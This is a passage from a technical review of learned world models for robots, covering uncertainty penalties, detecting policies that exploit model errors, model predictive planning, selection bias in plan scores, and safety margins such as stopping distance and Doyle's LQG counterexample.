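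Tests on the real ANYmal D and Unitree G1 showed the same pattern. With λ = 0.2 the robots had unstable gaits and frequent collisions, with 2.0 they barely moved, and with 1.0 they walked stably. Li and colleagues describe these differences in words and pictures but don't give a score for each setting.

The right λ depends on the scale of both the reward and the uncertainty estimate. The ensemble's disagreement also understates the model's errors by an amount that changes along the rollout, so another model may need a very different value. Imagined reward can't be used to choose λ, since it was high at the settings that failed. The candidates have to be tested outside the model, and a physics simulator is a safer place to start than hardware, where testing λ = 0.2 risks the collisions that the penalty is meant to prevent.

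In a simulated comparison of offline methods, Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and no penalty. Leaving out the penalty led to falls and collisions for walking robots, but it mattered less for an arm reaching for a target, as long as the recordings covered the task well. Recordings from many stages of a policy's training worked about as well as recordings from an expert policy, and better than those from random or half-trained policies.

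### What an hour of real data added

To add real data, ANYmal D walked on its own for about an hour and recorded 200,000 transitions. A program picked random velocity commands and calculated where each would take the robot. If a command would take it outside a rectangular safety area, the program picked another, and after several failed tries it sent the robot back towards the centre. A person could move the area with a joystick.

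Li and colleagues then trained policies on different mixtures of real and simulated data, each totalling a million transitions, and tested them on the real robot.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the real data scored 0.79, and a model-free policy trained in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The best mixture beat the model-free policy by 0.03, which is no more than the uncertainty reported for the mixture's score. But it clearly beat both the collecting policy and the policy trained on simulated data alone, so the hour of walking was useful.

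Li and colleagues attribute the drop with more real data to a lack of variety, since a robot that walks safely records few failures. But each real transition replaced a simulated one, so the last policy had 600,000 fewer simulated transitions than the first, and the experiment doesn't show that the real data did any harm. Adding the real data to a fixed set of one million simulated transitions would have tested this. It's also unclear where the larger amounts of real data came from, because 600,000 transitions at 50 Hz take more than three hours to collect and the paper describes only one hour of collection.

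The best policy drew four fifths of its data from a physics simulator, although the paper's early title described training "without a physics simulator". The result supports a more modest use of RWM-U, in which a laboratory corrects its existing simulator with an hour of real walking data.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* offers an alternative to penalties for making a policy cautious with fixed recordings. It trains the policy to raise its return while adapting the model to lower it. A policy that does well in such a model can't depend on a single model error that happens to favor it. The tests covered simulated robots and the control of a fusion reactor, but no real robot.

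### Discounting false videos

A video model needs a different measure of reliability, because a false picture can look sharp. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to recognise when a generated clip shows something that would not have happened. To train it, they replay recorded actions in the video model and compare each eight-frame clip with the real footage on image content, scene depth and motion. A fourth measure rates image quality. The network learns to predict the combined result from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It doesn't need footage of what really followed, so it works during imagined practice.

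The score H runs from 0 for a reliable clip to 1 for a badly false one, and it reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3, a success in a clip with H = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. The method can therefore reduce the reward for an imagined success that would not have happened, but an attempt that the model wrongly shows failing still gets zero. The algorithm also compares each attempt with the others in its group and rescales the differences, so if all the clips in a group are equally false, the reduction cancels out and training continues as if they were reliable.

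To check the network, people labelled 50 clips from the LIBERO simulator and judged 18 of them false. In pairs of one false and one faithful clip, the network scored the false clip higher 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, because the false clips tended to look better than the faithful ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the network is trained to predict.

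The table gives success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The middle row is WoVR, an earlier method that uses the same video model without the discount.

| Policy | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before imagined practice | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| WoVR | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO, α = 0.3 | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Practising in the video model without the discount accounts for most of the improvement over the starting policy. The discount adds another 2.8 points on average, nearly all from the Spatial tasks, and slightly lowers success on the Goal tasks. A stronger discount (α = 1) raised success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, so α, like λ, needs tuning for each kind of task.

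Chen and colleagues also left out the part of WoVR that updates the video model as the policy changes, so that every method used a fixed model. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show whether the discount still helps when new data keep correcting the model, as they did for the G1's box.

With HaWMPO, a real G1 robot put a tissue in a box in 17 of 20 attempts and headphones on a stand in 15 of 20. It succeeded 16 and 13 times with WoVR, and 15 and 12 times with the starting policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

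A laboratory could combine the discount, which changes how much a false success counts, with WorldSample, which limits how much imagined data enters each training batch.

### Signs of exploitation

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting the model's errors is that imagined return keeps rising while real return stalls or falls. To check for this, an engineer has to pause training at intervals and run the current policy on the robot, or in a physics simulator if the policy might be dangerous. Both returns must cover the same number of steps from similar starting states and leave out any uncertainty penalty. Otherwise the gap may come from how the returns were calculated.

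A gap between predicted and actual return can also mean that the model overestimates the return of every policy. Testing a policy that was never trained in the model helps distinguish this from exploitation. Suppose the model predicts a return of 80 for the policy that collected the data, and the robot achieves 78. If the model then predicts 120 for the new policy and the robot achieves 30, the problem is specific to the new policy, and exploitation is the likely cause. If the model overestimates both policies' returns by about the same amount, correcting its reward predictions may be enough.

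Imagined states that drift away from the recordings are an earlier warning, and the engineer can measure this drift without running the robot. After each round of training, the engineer can compare the distance from the imagined states to the nearest recorded ones with the same distance for held-out recordings. Some drift is necessary, because a policy that stays within the old data can't discover much. Drift is suspicious when it grows from one round to the next and most of the new reward comes from the unfamiliar states. Rising ensemble disagreement can point to the same problem.

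It also helps to watch individual rollouts, starting with the highest-scoring ones, because exploits are most common among them. Anyone watching the G1's best imagined attempts could have seen the box jump. If a body-state model predicted slightly too much grip under each foot, the error would be much harder to see, and the comparison with real return matters most for errors like this.

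## Planning with the model while the robot moves

Model predictive control plans with the world model during the task, so if an engineer improves the model, the next plan uses the improved version. But like policy training, the search for a plan favours actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones.

### One planning cycle

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, used a latent model to plan the movements of a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. The goal was a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup held above the table. Each action consisted of four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. The planner worked in a cycle:

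1. Encode the current camera images.
2. Draw 4,096 random sequences of five actions.
3. Roll out each sequence in the model.
4. Score each one by how close its last predicted state comes to the encoded goal photograph.
5. Draw new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 10 to 15 rounds in all.
6. Execute the first two actions of the result. Many planners execute only the first.
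7. Look through the cameras again and start over, using the rest of the old plan as a first guess.

The refinement in step 5 follows the cross-entropy method. For every number in the sequence, the planner keeps a mean and a standard deviation and draws candidates from that normal distribution. It then recalculates both from the best 20 candidates. The distributions narrow over the rounds, and the planner returns the final means. If the distributions narrow too fast, the search can settle on a mediocre plan. Blending the old standard deviation into the new one slows the narrowing, and Zholus and colleagues gave the old value a weight of 70% for the hand's movement.

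Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the candidates instead, with weights that rise exponentially with their scores R:

weight of plan i = exp(Rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ/τ)

With τ = 1, plans that score 10, 9 and 8 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A smaller τ gives the highest-scoring plan more of the weight. Many implementations combine the two methods by discarding all but the best plans before computing the weights.

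By 2018 this kind of planning worked well with neural networks in simulation. PETS, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), used an ensemble whose members each predict a distribution over next states. To score each candidate sequence, the planner sends many imagined copies of the robot through the ensemble and draws a random next state for each copy at every step (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO. Those ratios don't measure the advantage of planning today, because model-free methods that update many times per real step came later.

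### What a new measurement repairs

A new measurement removes the state error that has built up along a rollout, because the next plan starts from the robot's actual state. It does not correct bias in the model, which affects every plan.

Replanning at every step can turn a growing error into a constant one. Suppose a cart should stay at position zero. The model predicts that it moves exactly as commanded, but the floor slopes a little, so the cart also rolls back one centimetre per step. A single 100-step plan would leave it a metre away. If the planner instead measures the position at every step and commands the cart straight back to zero, the cart ends each step one centimetre away. If the planner corrects only a tenth of the distance at each step, the cart comes to rest ten centimetres from zero, where the correction balances the roll.

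*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit on hardware. Its planner ran 50 times a second on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, as it tried to cross two sloping panels covered with Teflon. With a model trained only in simulation, the planner failed in all 15 attempts. The model predicted a firm foothold where the foot was about to slide, so every new plan relied on grip that wasn't there. Training on real data corrected the model, and the same planner then succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

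Replanning also cannot undo what has already happened. Once a robot has tipped so far that no command can stop the fall, the planner can only choose between bad outcomes. *Explore Where It Matters* (Levy, Bouton and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with ERNEST, a 75-kilogram test rover for planetary missions. Some of its failed climbs ended with the wheels stuck in ruts they had dug. The Mars rover Spirit also ended its mission trapped in weak soil.

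*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how much replanning improves success on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 attempts at each. When the planner received only the first image and then relied on its own predictions, it succeeded in 23% of attempts with five-step rollouts. Giving it a new image after every step raised this to 30%. With 30-step rollouts, which are long enough to reach the goal in many tasks, the new images raised success from 36% to 52%. Knowing the arm's exact position helps less when the rollouts are too short to show which way leads to the goal.

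### Why the winning plan is overrated

Picking the best-scoring plan has the same selection effect as picking the best-scoring policy. If a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the highest score is on average 3.24s too high. The average overestimate is 2.51s for 100 plans and 3.85s for 10,000, so the effect grows slowly as the search gets larger.

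Real plans differ in quality. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation q, then among 1,000 plans the winner is on average

overrated by 3.24s²/√(s² + q²)

better than the average plan by 3.24q²/√(s² + q²)

When the spread in the candidates' true quality (q) is three times the spread in the model's scoring errors (s), the model overrates the winner by 1.0s, but the winner is still 9.2s better than average, so the search is well worth doing. When q is a third of s, the model overrates the winner by 3.1s, and the winner is only 0.3s better than average. As a planner refines its candidates, they become more alike and q falls relative to s, so late rounds may select mostly for the model's errors.

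The errors are rarely independent, because all the plans start from the same state and run through the same model. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ and the plans are equally good, the average overrating of the chosen plan falls to 3.24s√(1 − ρ), which is 2.3s for ρ = 0.5 and 1.0s for ρ = 0.9. The error that all plans share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen, but it still makes the scores wrong. For example, if the floor is more slippery than the model predicts, every plan that involves walking may look too good, and comparing those plans won't reveal it.

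Errors shared within a group of similar plans are more troublesome. Suppose the 1,000 plans fall into ten groups by where the robot puts its foot, and all 100 plans in a group have the same error. The top-scoring plan is overrated by only 1.54s, as if there were ten plans. But the 20 top-scoring plans all come from the same overrated group, so averaging them, as the cross-entropy method does, keeps the error. With independent errors, the average would be a new plan whose error could be positive or negative. Averaging the scores of several models helps if their errors differ. Five models with independent errors would reduce s by more than half.

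A planner can also limit its search to actions proposed by a trained policy. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used the world model to choose among them. With nearby subgoals taken from expert demonstrations, this raised success across the 16 tasks from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, success peaked at 16 proposals. Choosing among proposals can't help when all of them are poor, and success stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or movements.

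### How far ahead to plan

A planner that looks H steps ahead can add a learned value estimate V for everything that follows, as policy training does with short rollouts. Suppose errors in the model put the predicted reward at step k wrong by at most mₖ, and the value estimate is wrong by at most ξ. The plan's score is then wrong by at most

(m₁ + γm₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹m_H) + γᴴξ

The first part grows with H and the second shrinks. One more step adds γᴴ × m_next to the first part, where m_next is the reward error at step H + 1, and takes γᴴ(1 − γ)ξ off the second. The factor γᴴ cancels, so looking one step further lowers the bound as long as

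m_next < (1 − γ)ξ

The table works this out for γ = 0.99 and a reward error that grows by 0.01 per step.

| Horizon H | Part from the model | Total for ξ = 10 | Total for ξ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 42.7 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 26.8 | 30.5 | 45.1 |

With the better value estimate (ξ = 10), the best horizon is about ten steps, though anything up to 20 is nearly as good, and improving V further would help far more than changing the horizon. With the worse estimate (ξ = 50), the best horizon is 50 steps, but it falls to 25 if the model's errors compound, with each step increasing the existing error by 5%. The true optimum is probably shorter still, because the planner applies V to a predicted state, which also gets less accurate as H grows.

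*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound on the loss in performance that includes a third error, for the amount by which the search misses the best sequence. In the notation of *TD-M(PC)²* (2025),

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴξ]

where C is the model's part and ε_p is the search error. The search gets harder with the horizon. Five steps of the Franka arm's four numbers make 20 numbers to choose, while 25 steps for the twelve joints of the Go2 make 300.

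Many planners for robot arms have no learned value function. They score a plan by how closely its predicted states resemble the goal. This score is a crude estimate of value, and it fails when the arm first has to move away from the goal, for example to get behind an object. Alrasheed and colleagues separated this problem from model error by replacing the learned model with the simulator. With perfect five-step predictions and scores based on the true positions of the hand and the objects, the planner succeeded 92% of the time on targets five steps away and 41% on targets 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time on the distant targets, so a better model would hardly have helped. Subgoals five steps apart raised success with the learned model from 30% to 76%, but they came from an expert's solution to the same episode.

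### Two planners on real arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from its robot training recordings. In ten trials per task in each laboratory, the arms always reached the target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, completed pick-and-place in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. For pick-and-place, the planner also received two photographs of intermediate goals, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination, and switched between goals after a fixed number of steps.

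Zholus and colleagues gave their planner only the final photograph. Their largest model, with eight billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and holding an object, and 27% at pick-and-place. The smallest, with 22 million, reached 30%, 2% and 17%. (They report 30 attempts per task, but a 2% rate would require more.) Lifting clearly improved with model size, and only models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Pick-and-place improved much less. Its success rate was lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, probably in part because the planner had no intermediate photographs, although the objects and camera setups also differed.

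In simulation, Zholus and colleagues also found that larger models became consistently better at reaching around an obstacle only after rollout training was lengthened from two steps to ten. Alrasheed and colleagues, who kept the planning horizon at five steps, found no benefit from training on rollouts longer than five steps. The two results may not conflict, since Zholus and colleagues also raised the image resolution when they lengthened the rollouts.

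### Computing time and delay

The planning horizon also has to be short enough to compute in the time available. On one graphics processor, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, looking only one step ahead. Cosmos, a video model tested on the same arm, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidate actions. That is about 0.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 2 milliseconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. A full pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would have taken over an hour.

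| Robot and model | Candidates per round × rounds | Steps ahead | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 × 10 | 1 | 16 s |
| Franka arm, RoboJEPA | 4,096 × 10 | 5 | Several seconds, on several processors |
| ERNEST rover | about 1,000 × 10 | 10 | At most 0.5 s |
| Unitree Go2 | about 470 × 8 | 25 | At most 0.02 s |

The Go2's planner runs on a laptop and evaluates more than 90,000 predicted states in each 20-millisecond step. Its model uses a latent state of 64 numbers, compared with about 360,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. The model's network predicts all 25 states in one pass instead of feeding each prediction back in.

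Both Franka planners used blocking control, in which the arm finishes one movement and stands still until the next command arrives. This is acceptable when nothing else on the table moves, but a walking robot would fall over while it waited. If the robot keeps moving during the search, the plan starts from an outdated state. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 2 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay and 50 centimetres during a half-second delay. The planner can compensate by predicting where the robot will be when the new command takes effect and planning from there, but then every plan starts with some uncorrected prediction error. Executing several actions per plan saves computation but has a similar drawback, because only the first action follows directly from a measurement.

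### Correcting only the dynamics

SimDist, the method from *Simulation Distillation*, trains a complete planning system in a physics simulator and then corrects one part of it on the robot. *Simulation Distillation* appeared at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Several of the researchers behind it had earlier taught the Go1 to walk with three minutes of data.

For the Go2, Levy and colleagues trained an expert policy in simulation with access to information a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction. They then recorded about 100 million time steps, equivalent to 23 days of simulated walking. Just over half of the actions came from the expert without added noise. The rest came from earlier, worse versions of the policy or contained bursts of random noise, so the recordings include stumbles and recoveries. From these data they trained an encoder for the sensor readings,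 a dynamics model, a reward model, a value function and a policy that suggests starting points for the search. On one graphics processor, generating the data took 7 hours and training took 28 hours.

On the robot, everything except the dynamics model stays frozen. The robot walks using the planner, and the dynamics model trains on the recordings to match its predicted latent states to the encoded observations that followed. This needs no reward measurements. Levy and colleagues argue that the reward model and value function only have to rank states correctly, and that the ranking carries over from simulation. A peg closer to its hole is better both in simulation and on hardware, even if the arm responds differently to commands. With the Go2's half-second horizon and γ = 0.99, the value at the end of the plan still has a weight of 0.78, so planning depends heavily on the ranking carrying over.

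The Go2 used 35.7 minutes of real data for the slippery panels and 32.1 minutes for the memory foam path, slightly more than the 15 to 30 minutes in the paper's summary. The table gives successful crossings out of 15 at three walking speeds.

| Method | Slippery panels | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the model from simulation | 0 | 5 |
| Policy that imitates the simulated expert | 3 | 4 |
| SimDist after real data | 14 | 15 |
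| IQL (model-free) | 0 | 6 |
| RLPD (model-free) | 0 | Not tested, because it made the robot unstable |

The model-free methods started from the imitating policy and used the same learned reward and the same amount of real data, so the comparison is fair for walking. On the panels, both ended up worse than the policy they started from.

SimDist also learned to insert a peg and to screw a leg into a table with a UR5e arm. After roughly 100 attempts per task, its success rate was typically about twice that of the best alternative. The comparison is less even here because two of the model-free methods received a reward only for finishing the task, while SimDist had a detailed reward model from simulation. However, the model-free methods had 20 human demonstrations that SimDist did not.

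Further tests support the choice of which parts to freeze. When Levy and colleagues let the encoder change during real training on the peg task, performance collapsed because the frozen reward and value networks received encodings they had not been trained on. Letting the value function change also made the robot lose what it had learned. The variety of the simulated data mattered as much, since a planner tries many bad actions in the model. In simulation, the full method inserted the peg in 90% of attempts, but in only 10% when the same amount of data came from the expert alone.

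The value function from simulation is frozen, so if it ranks two real outcomes wrongly, more real data won't correct it. Levy and colleagues expect that near-perfect success may require updating it too.

### Exploring where the errors matter

The rover study builds on SimDist and adds a way to choose which data to collect. The rover, ERNEST, can swivel and tilt its front axle, which lets it crawl up soft slopes by anchoring some wheels while it moves others. Levy and colleagues trained its model in two simulated worlds where the rover never needed to crawl up a slope. One had no slopes, and the other had slopes firm enough to drive up.

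Their method, TERRA, trains the dynamics model on a weighted error:

c₁‖ô − o‖² + c₂‖∇R ⊙ (ô − o)‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted observation ô and the real one. The second multiplies each component of the difference by how strongly the reward R depends on it, so an error in forward travel counts heavily and an error in the wheel forces adds nothing. A second network learns to predict the combined error for each candidate plan, and the planner adds that prediction to the plan's score as a bonus. This is the opposite of the uncertainty penalty that protects policies trained on fixed recordings. The rover can collect new data, so it benefits from going where the model is wrong. The bonus shrinks as the model improves.

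The table shows results from 100 repetitions on a simulated soft slope of 20 degrees. Energy is the total the rover used, up to and including its first successful climb.

| Method | Trained without slopes: success at trial 5 | Energy | Trained on firm slopes: success at trial 5 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERRA | 91% | 50 kJ | 89% | 52 kJ |
| Without the bonus | 85% | 57 kJ | 85% | 61 kJ |
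| Without the weighting | 73% | 81 kJ | 86% | 60 kJ |
| Without either | 61% | 79 kJ | 87% | 57 kJ |

Both parts clearly helped with the model that had never seen a slope. With the other model, they saved a modest amount of energy but left the success rate about the same. Several competing methods that reward novelty or disagreement had a lower overall prediction error than TERRA but climbed less well. One of them had reduced its error largely in wheel forces and terrain heights, which the reward doesn't use.

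On a real 15-degree slope of damp imitation Mars soil, ERNEST reached the top by the third trial with the model trained on firm slopes and by the fifth with the other model. It planned and updated its model twice a second on its own computer. The hardware trials show that a robot can adapt this quickly, but they don't show how much the targeted exploration contributed, because Levy and colleagues didn't run the competing methods on the real rover.

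A bonus for model errors can also lead a robot into danger. In another simulated test, the planner rejected every plan in which the rover's predicted roll exceeded 15 degrees. Violations of that limit fell from 14.2% to 2.4%, with almost no loss in climbing success. Some violations remained, probably because the planner checks the limit using the model's predictions, and the bonus steers the rover towards situations where those predictions are wrong.

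## When planning with an imperfect model becomes unsafe

A high average reward isn't evidence that a planner is safe. Suppose planner A earns 90 points on every run, while planner B earns 100 points on 99 runs out of 100 and 0 on the other, when it breaks one of the robot's legs. Planner B has the higher average, 99 against 90, but it breaks about ten legs in a thousand runs. A planner can also perform poorly without being dangerous. If it makes the robot wander in circles, the robot wastes time but isn't damaged, and a later plan may do better.

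### Recoverable states

On hardware, staying safe means staying in states from which some available sequence of actions still avoids harm. Control theorists call the set of these states the viability kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that avoiding failure at each step isn't enough, because a robot can be in a state where it hasn't failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) calculates where this happens for a simple model of a hopping robot. If a hop peaks below a normalised height of 0.675, every available action makes the next hop lower, until the body hits the ground. A reward for forward speed could look normal until then.

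Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use a score that captures this. Let l be a safety margin that is negative once harm has occurred. The safety value of a state is

V = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest l that the robot ever reaches

If V is negative, even the safest policy leads to harm. V is based on a minimum over time, so a later good stretch can't make up for a bad moment as it can in a return, which adds up rewards.

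For legged robots, engineers can rarely calculate the full set of recoverable states. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) notes that there are few tools for doing so, even when it's clear what counts as a fall. A state also counts as recoverable if any action could save the robot, even though the planner may not find that action. A more practical safe set contains the states from which the robot's fallback, such as braking or sitting down, works in tests.

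### Room to stop

Many wheeled robots are safe once they stand still. Such a robot can still avoid a fixed obstacle if

clearance > vt + v²/(2a) + e

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration, and e the error in its predicted position over the whole time it takes to stop. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 m/s² and an error of 0.12 metres, it needs

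0.10 + 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.47 m

The stop takes 0.6 seconds, or 30 predictions at 50 Hz, so the model's one-step error is a poor guide to e. The table shows how the requirement changes if the prediction error grows by 0.2 metres per second, which gives the 0.12 metres above over a 0.6-second stop.

| Situation | Travel during delay | Braking | Prediction error | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
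| As above | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.12 m | 0.47 m |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | 0.71 m |
| Slippery floor, braking at 1 m/s² | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.22 m | 0.82 m |
| Speed of 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 0.22 m | 1.42 m |

Doubling the robot's speed triples the required clearance. If the obstacle is moving towards the robot, the clearance must also include the distance the obstacle covers while the robot stops. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 0.84 metres during the 0.6-second stop, which raises the required clearance from 0.47 to 1.31 metres. e should be close to the largest error the robot will meet. If 0.12 metres is only the average error, a robot that leaves no more than the required clearance will hit the obstacle in some of its stops.

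The delay includes the time taken by sensing, communication, planning and the motors' response. *Physical AI* describes a Unitree G1 humanoid whose laser scanners and joint sensors at first sent their data through the same software pipeline, which delayed both considerably. A correct map is useless if it arrives after the robot has had to act. Errors can also combine, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the delay leaves too little time to stop.

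To test the condition, an engineer can command full stops from top speed on the most slippery floor the robot will use, and compare where the robot stops with where the model predicted. The formula doesn't suit robots that are unsafe when they stop. A quadrotor that cuts its motors falls, and a trotting robot that freezes mid-stride may tip over. For these robots, the engineer has to replace the braking distance with the space the robot needs to land or regain its balance.

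### Failures missing from the data

A planner can avoid only the harm that its model predicts. The models that missed most of ANYmal D's falls had learned from a recording that contained no falls. Singh also found a thigh touching the ground in only one row out of 10,000 in that recording.

Failures are rare in recordings partly because operators prevent them and partly because a crash may produce no measurements. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) address the second problem with a method that learns from measured values when an attempt succeeds and from the fact of failure alone when it doesn't. They tested it on a real jumping quadruped. A world model trained only on complete transitions would leave out such failed attempts, so its data would make the robot look safer than it is.

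Before relying on a planner, an engineer can list the kinds of harm that matter and count the recorded examples of each. If a kind of harm has no examples, the engineer has no basis for trusting the model to predict it. Even after n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Twenty such runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%.

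### Plans that look safe by mistake

A search favours plans that the model overrates, and it can also favour unsafe plans that pass the model's safety check. Suppose 100 of a planner's 1,000 candidate plans would hit the corner of a table, and the model predicts 98 of those collisions. Of the 902 plans that look safe, only two, or 0.2%, would cause a collision. But cutting the corner is the quickest way to the goal, so those two plans may well have the highest scores, and the planner can choose a collision even though the model detects 98% of them.

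In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) report that the original planner, MoDem, sometimes chose consecutive actions that were far apart, which produced dangerous forces on a real Franka arm. MoDem searched the whole range of possible actions, although its model and value function had been trained only on data close to a few demonstrations. Elsewhere, their predictions weren't yet accurate enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

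An engineer can test whether the planner is selecting for the model's errors by running plans it chose and random candidates from the same starting states, either in a physics simulator or at low speed. If the model overestimates clearance more for the chosen plans, the planner is doing so, and the engineer has to estimate e from those plans.

### Unstable robots and strong corrections

Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, analyse a vehicle on a track whose motor may be stronger or weaker than the model assumes. If x is the distance from the target, u the command and m the motor's true strength divided by its modelled strength, then

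xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + muₖ

Near the target, the planner commands u = −0.6x, where x is the distance to the target. Each step multiplies that distance by 1 − 0.6m, where m is the motor's actual strength divided by its modelled strength. The vehicle therefore reaches the target as long as m is between 0 and 3.3. For a general correction u = −gx, the upper limit on m is 2/g. If the planner corrects the whole distance at once (g = 1), the motor can be up to twice as strong as modelled. If g = 1.8, it can be only 11% stronger.

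For an unstable robot, m also has a lower limit. If the distance to the target doubles at every step without control, a planner with g = 2 and a perfect model would bring the robot to the target in a single step. With an imperfect model, the same planner keeps the robot stable only if m is between 0.5 and 1.5. Below 0.5, the motor is too weak to offset the growth in distance.

These planners measure the state exactly. Most robots have to estimate part of it with a model, and in 1978 John Doyle showed that the tolerance can then almost disappear. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control combines two optimal parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a regulator turns the estimate into the command that minimises a quadratic cost. With exact measurements, the regulator alone is known to remain stable even if the motor has only about half its modelled strength. Doyle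 asked whether the combination has any such guarantee, and answered with a counterexample:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller observes only y, w and v are random noise, and m is 1 in the model. Let q be the weight on errors in the state compared with control effort, and s the strength of the noise w. The optimal regulator multiplies both estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter multiplies each surprise in the measurement by d = 2 + √(4 + s). For the whole system to be stable, 1 + (1 − m)df has to be positive, which means that

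m < 1 + 1/(df)

| q and s | Excess motor strength that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The controller is optimal for its model in every row. As q and s rise, it reacts more strongly to its estimate and to each new measurement, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Doyle added that the same can happen with systems that are stable without control.

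The counterexample implies that neither an optimal plan nor a small prediction error guarantees stability with a learned model. A learned model of a robot is unlikely to match a motor's strength to within 0.01%. But the counterexample doesn't imply that planners with learned models are usually this fragile. The last row uses extreme settings, and Kuntz and Rawlings note that the margin in such linear problems is never exactly zero, although it has no guaranteed size. Learned models and their planners are also nonlinear, so Doyle's formula doesn't apply to them directly, and limits on motor force may turn an instability into steady shaking.

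Engineers have to measure the margin for each design. They can multiply every command by a factor slightly above or below 1, then move the factor further from 1 until the robot starts to oscillate. They can run this test first in simulation and then on a robot held by a safety line.

### Contacts with two outcomes

A small error can make a robot's foot miss a stair. If the planner aims one centimetre inside the edge, and the foot's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two centimetres, the foot misses in 31% of attempts. A model that predicts the average of these two outcomes might show the body sinking slightly, which looks harmless but never happens. The Unitree Go2's slips on the Teflon panels are a real example of this problem.

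To find such contacts, the engineer can rerun the plan in a simulator, shifting each planned contact in several directions by the largest measured position error, and repeat it with lower friction. If any of these variations leaves the robot in a state it can't recover from, the plan has too little margin, even if its average outcome is good.

### A robot or floor that has changed

A learned model describes the robot and its surroundings as they were when the training data was recorded. If someone adds a payload, the floor gets wet or a gear wears down, the same command has a different effect. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in one slippery area, which the training data did not include. The same increase, from 1 to 1.5 m/s, would roughly double the distance the robot in the stopping example needs for delay and braking, from 0.35 to 0.71 metres.

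The simulated car hit an obstacle even with a safety check based on ensemble disagreement. Disagreement was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it, because the camera image looked familiar and all the models in the ensemble made the same mistake. The gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, which makes it a better warning of changed dynamics, but it appears only after the car has started to slide.

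A longer delay can make a stable controller unstable. The planner with u = −0.6x tolerates a motor more than three times as strong as modelled. But if its position measurements are three steps old (0.06 seconds at 50 Hz) and it treats them as current, the vehicle overshoots and swings back and forth around the target, even with a perfect model of the motor.

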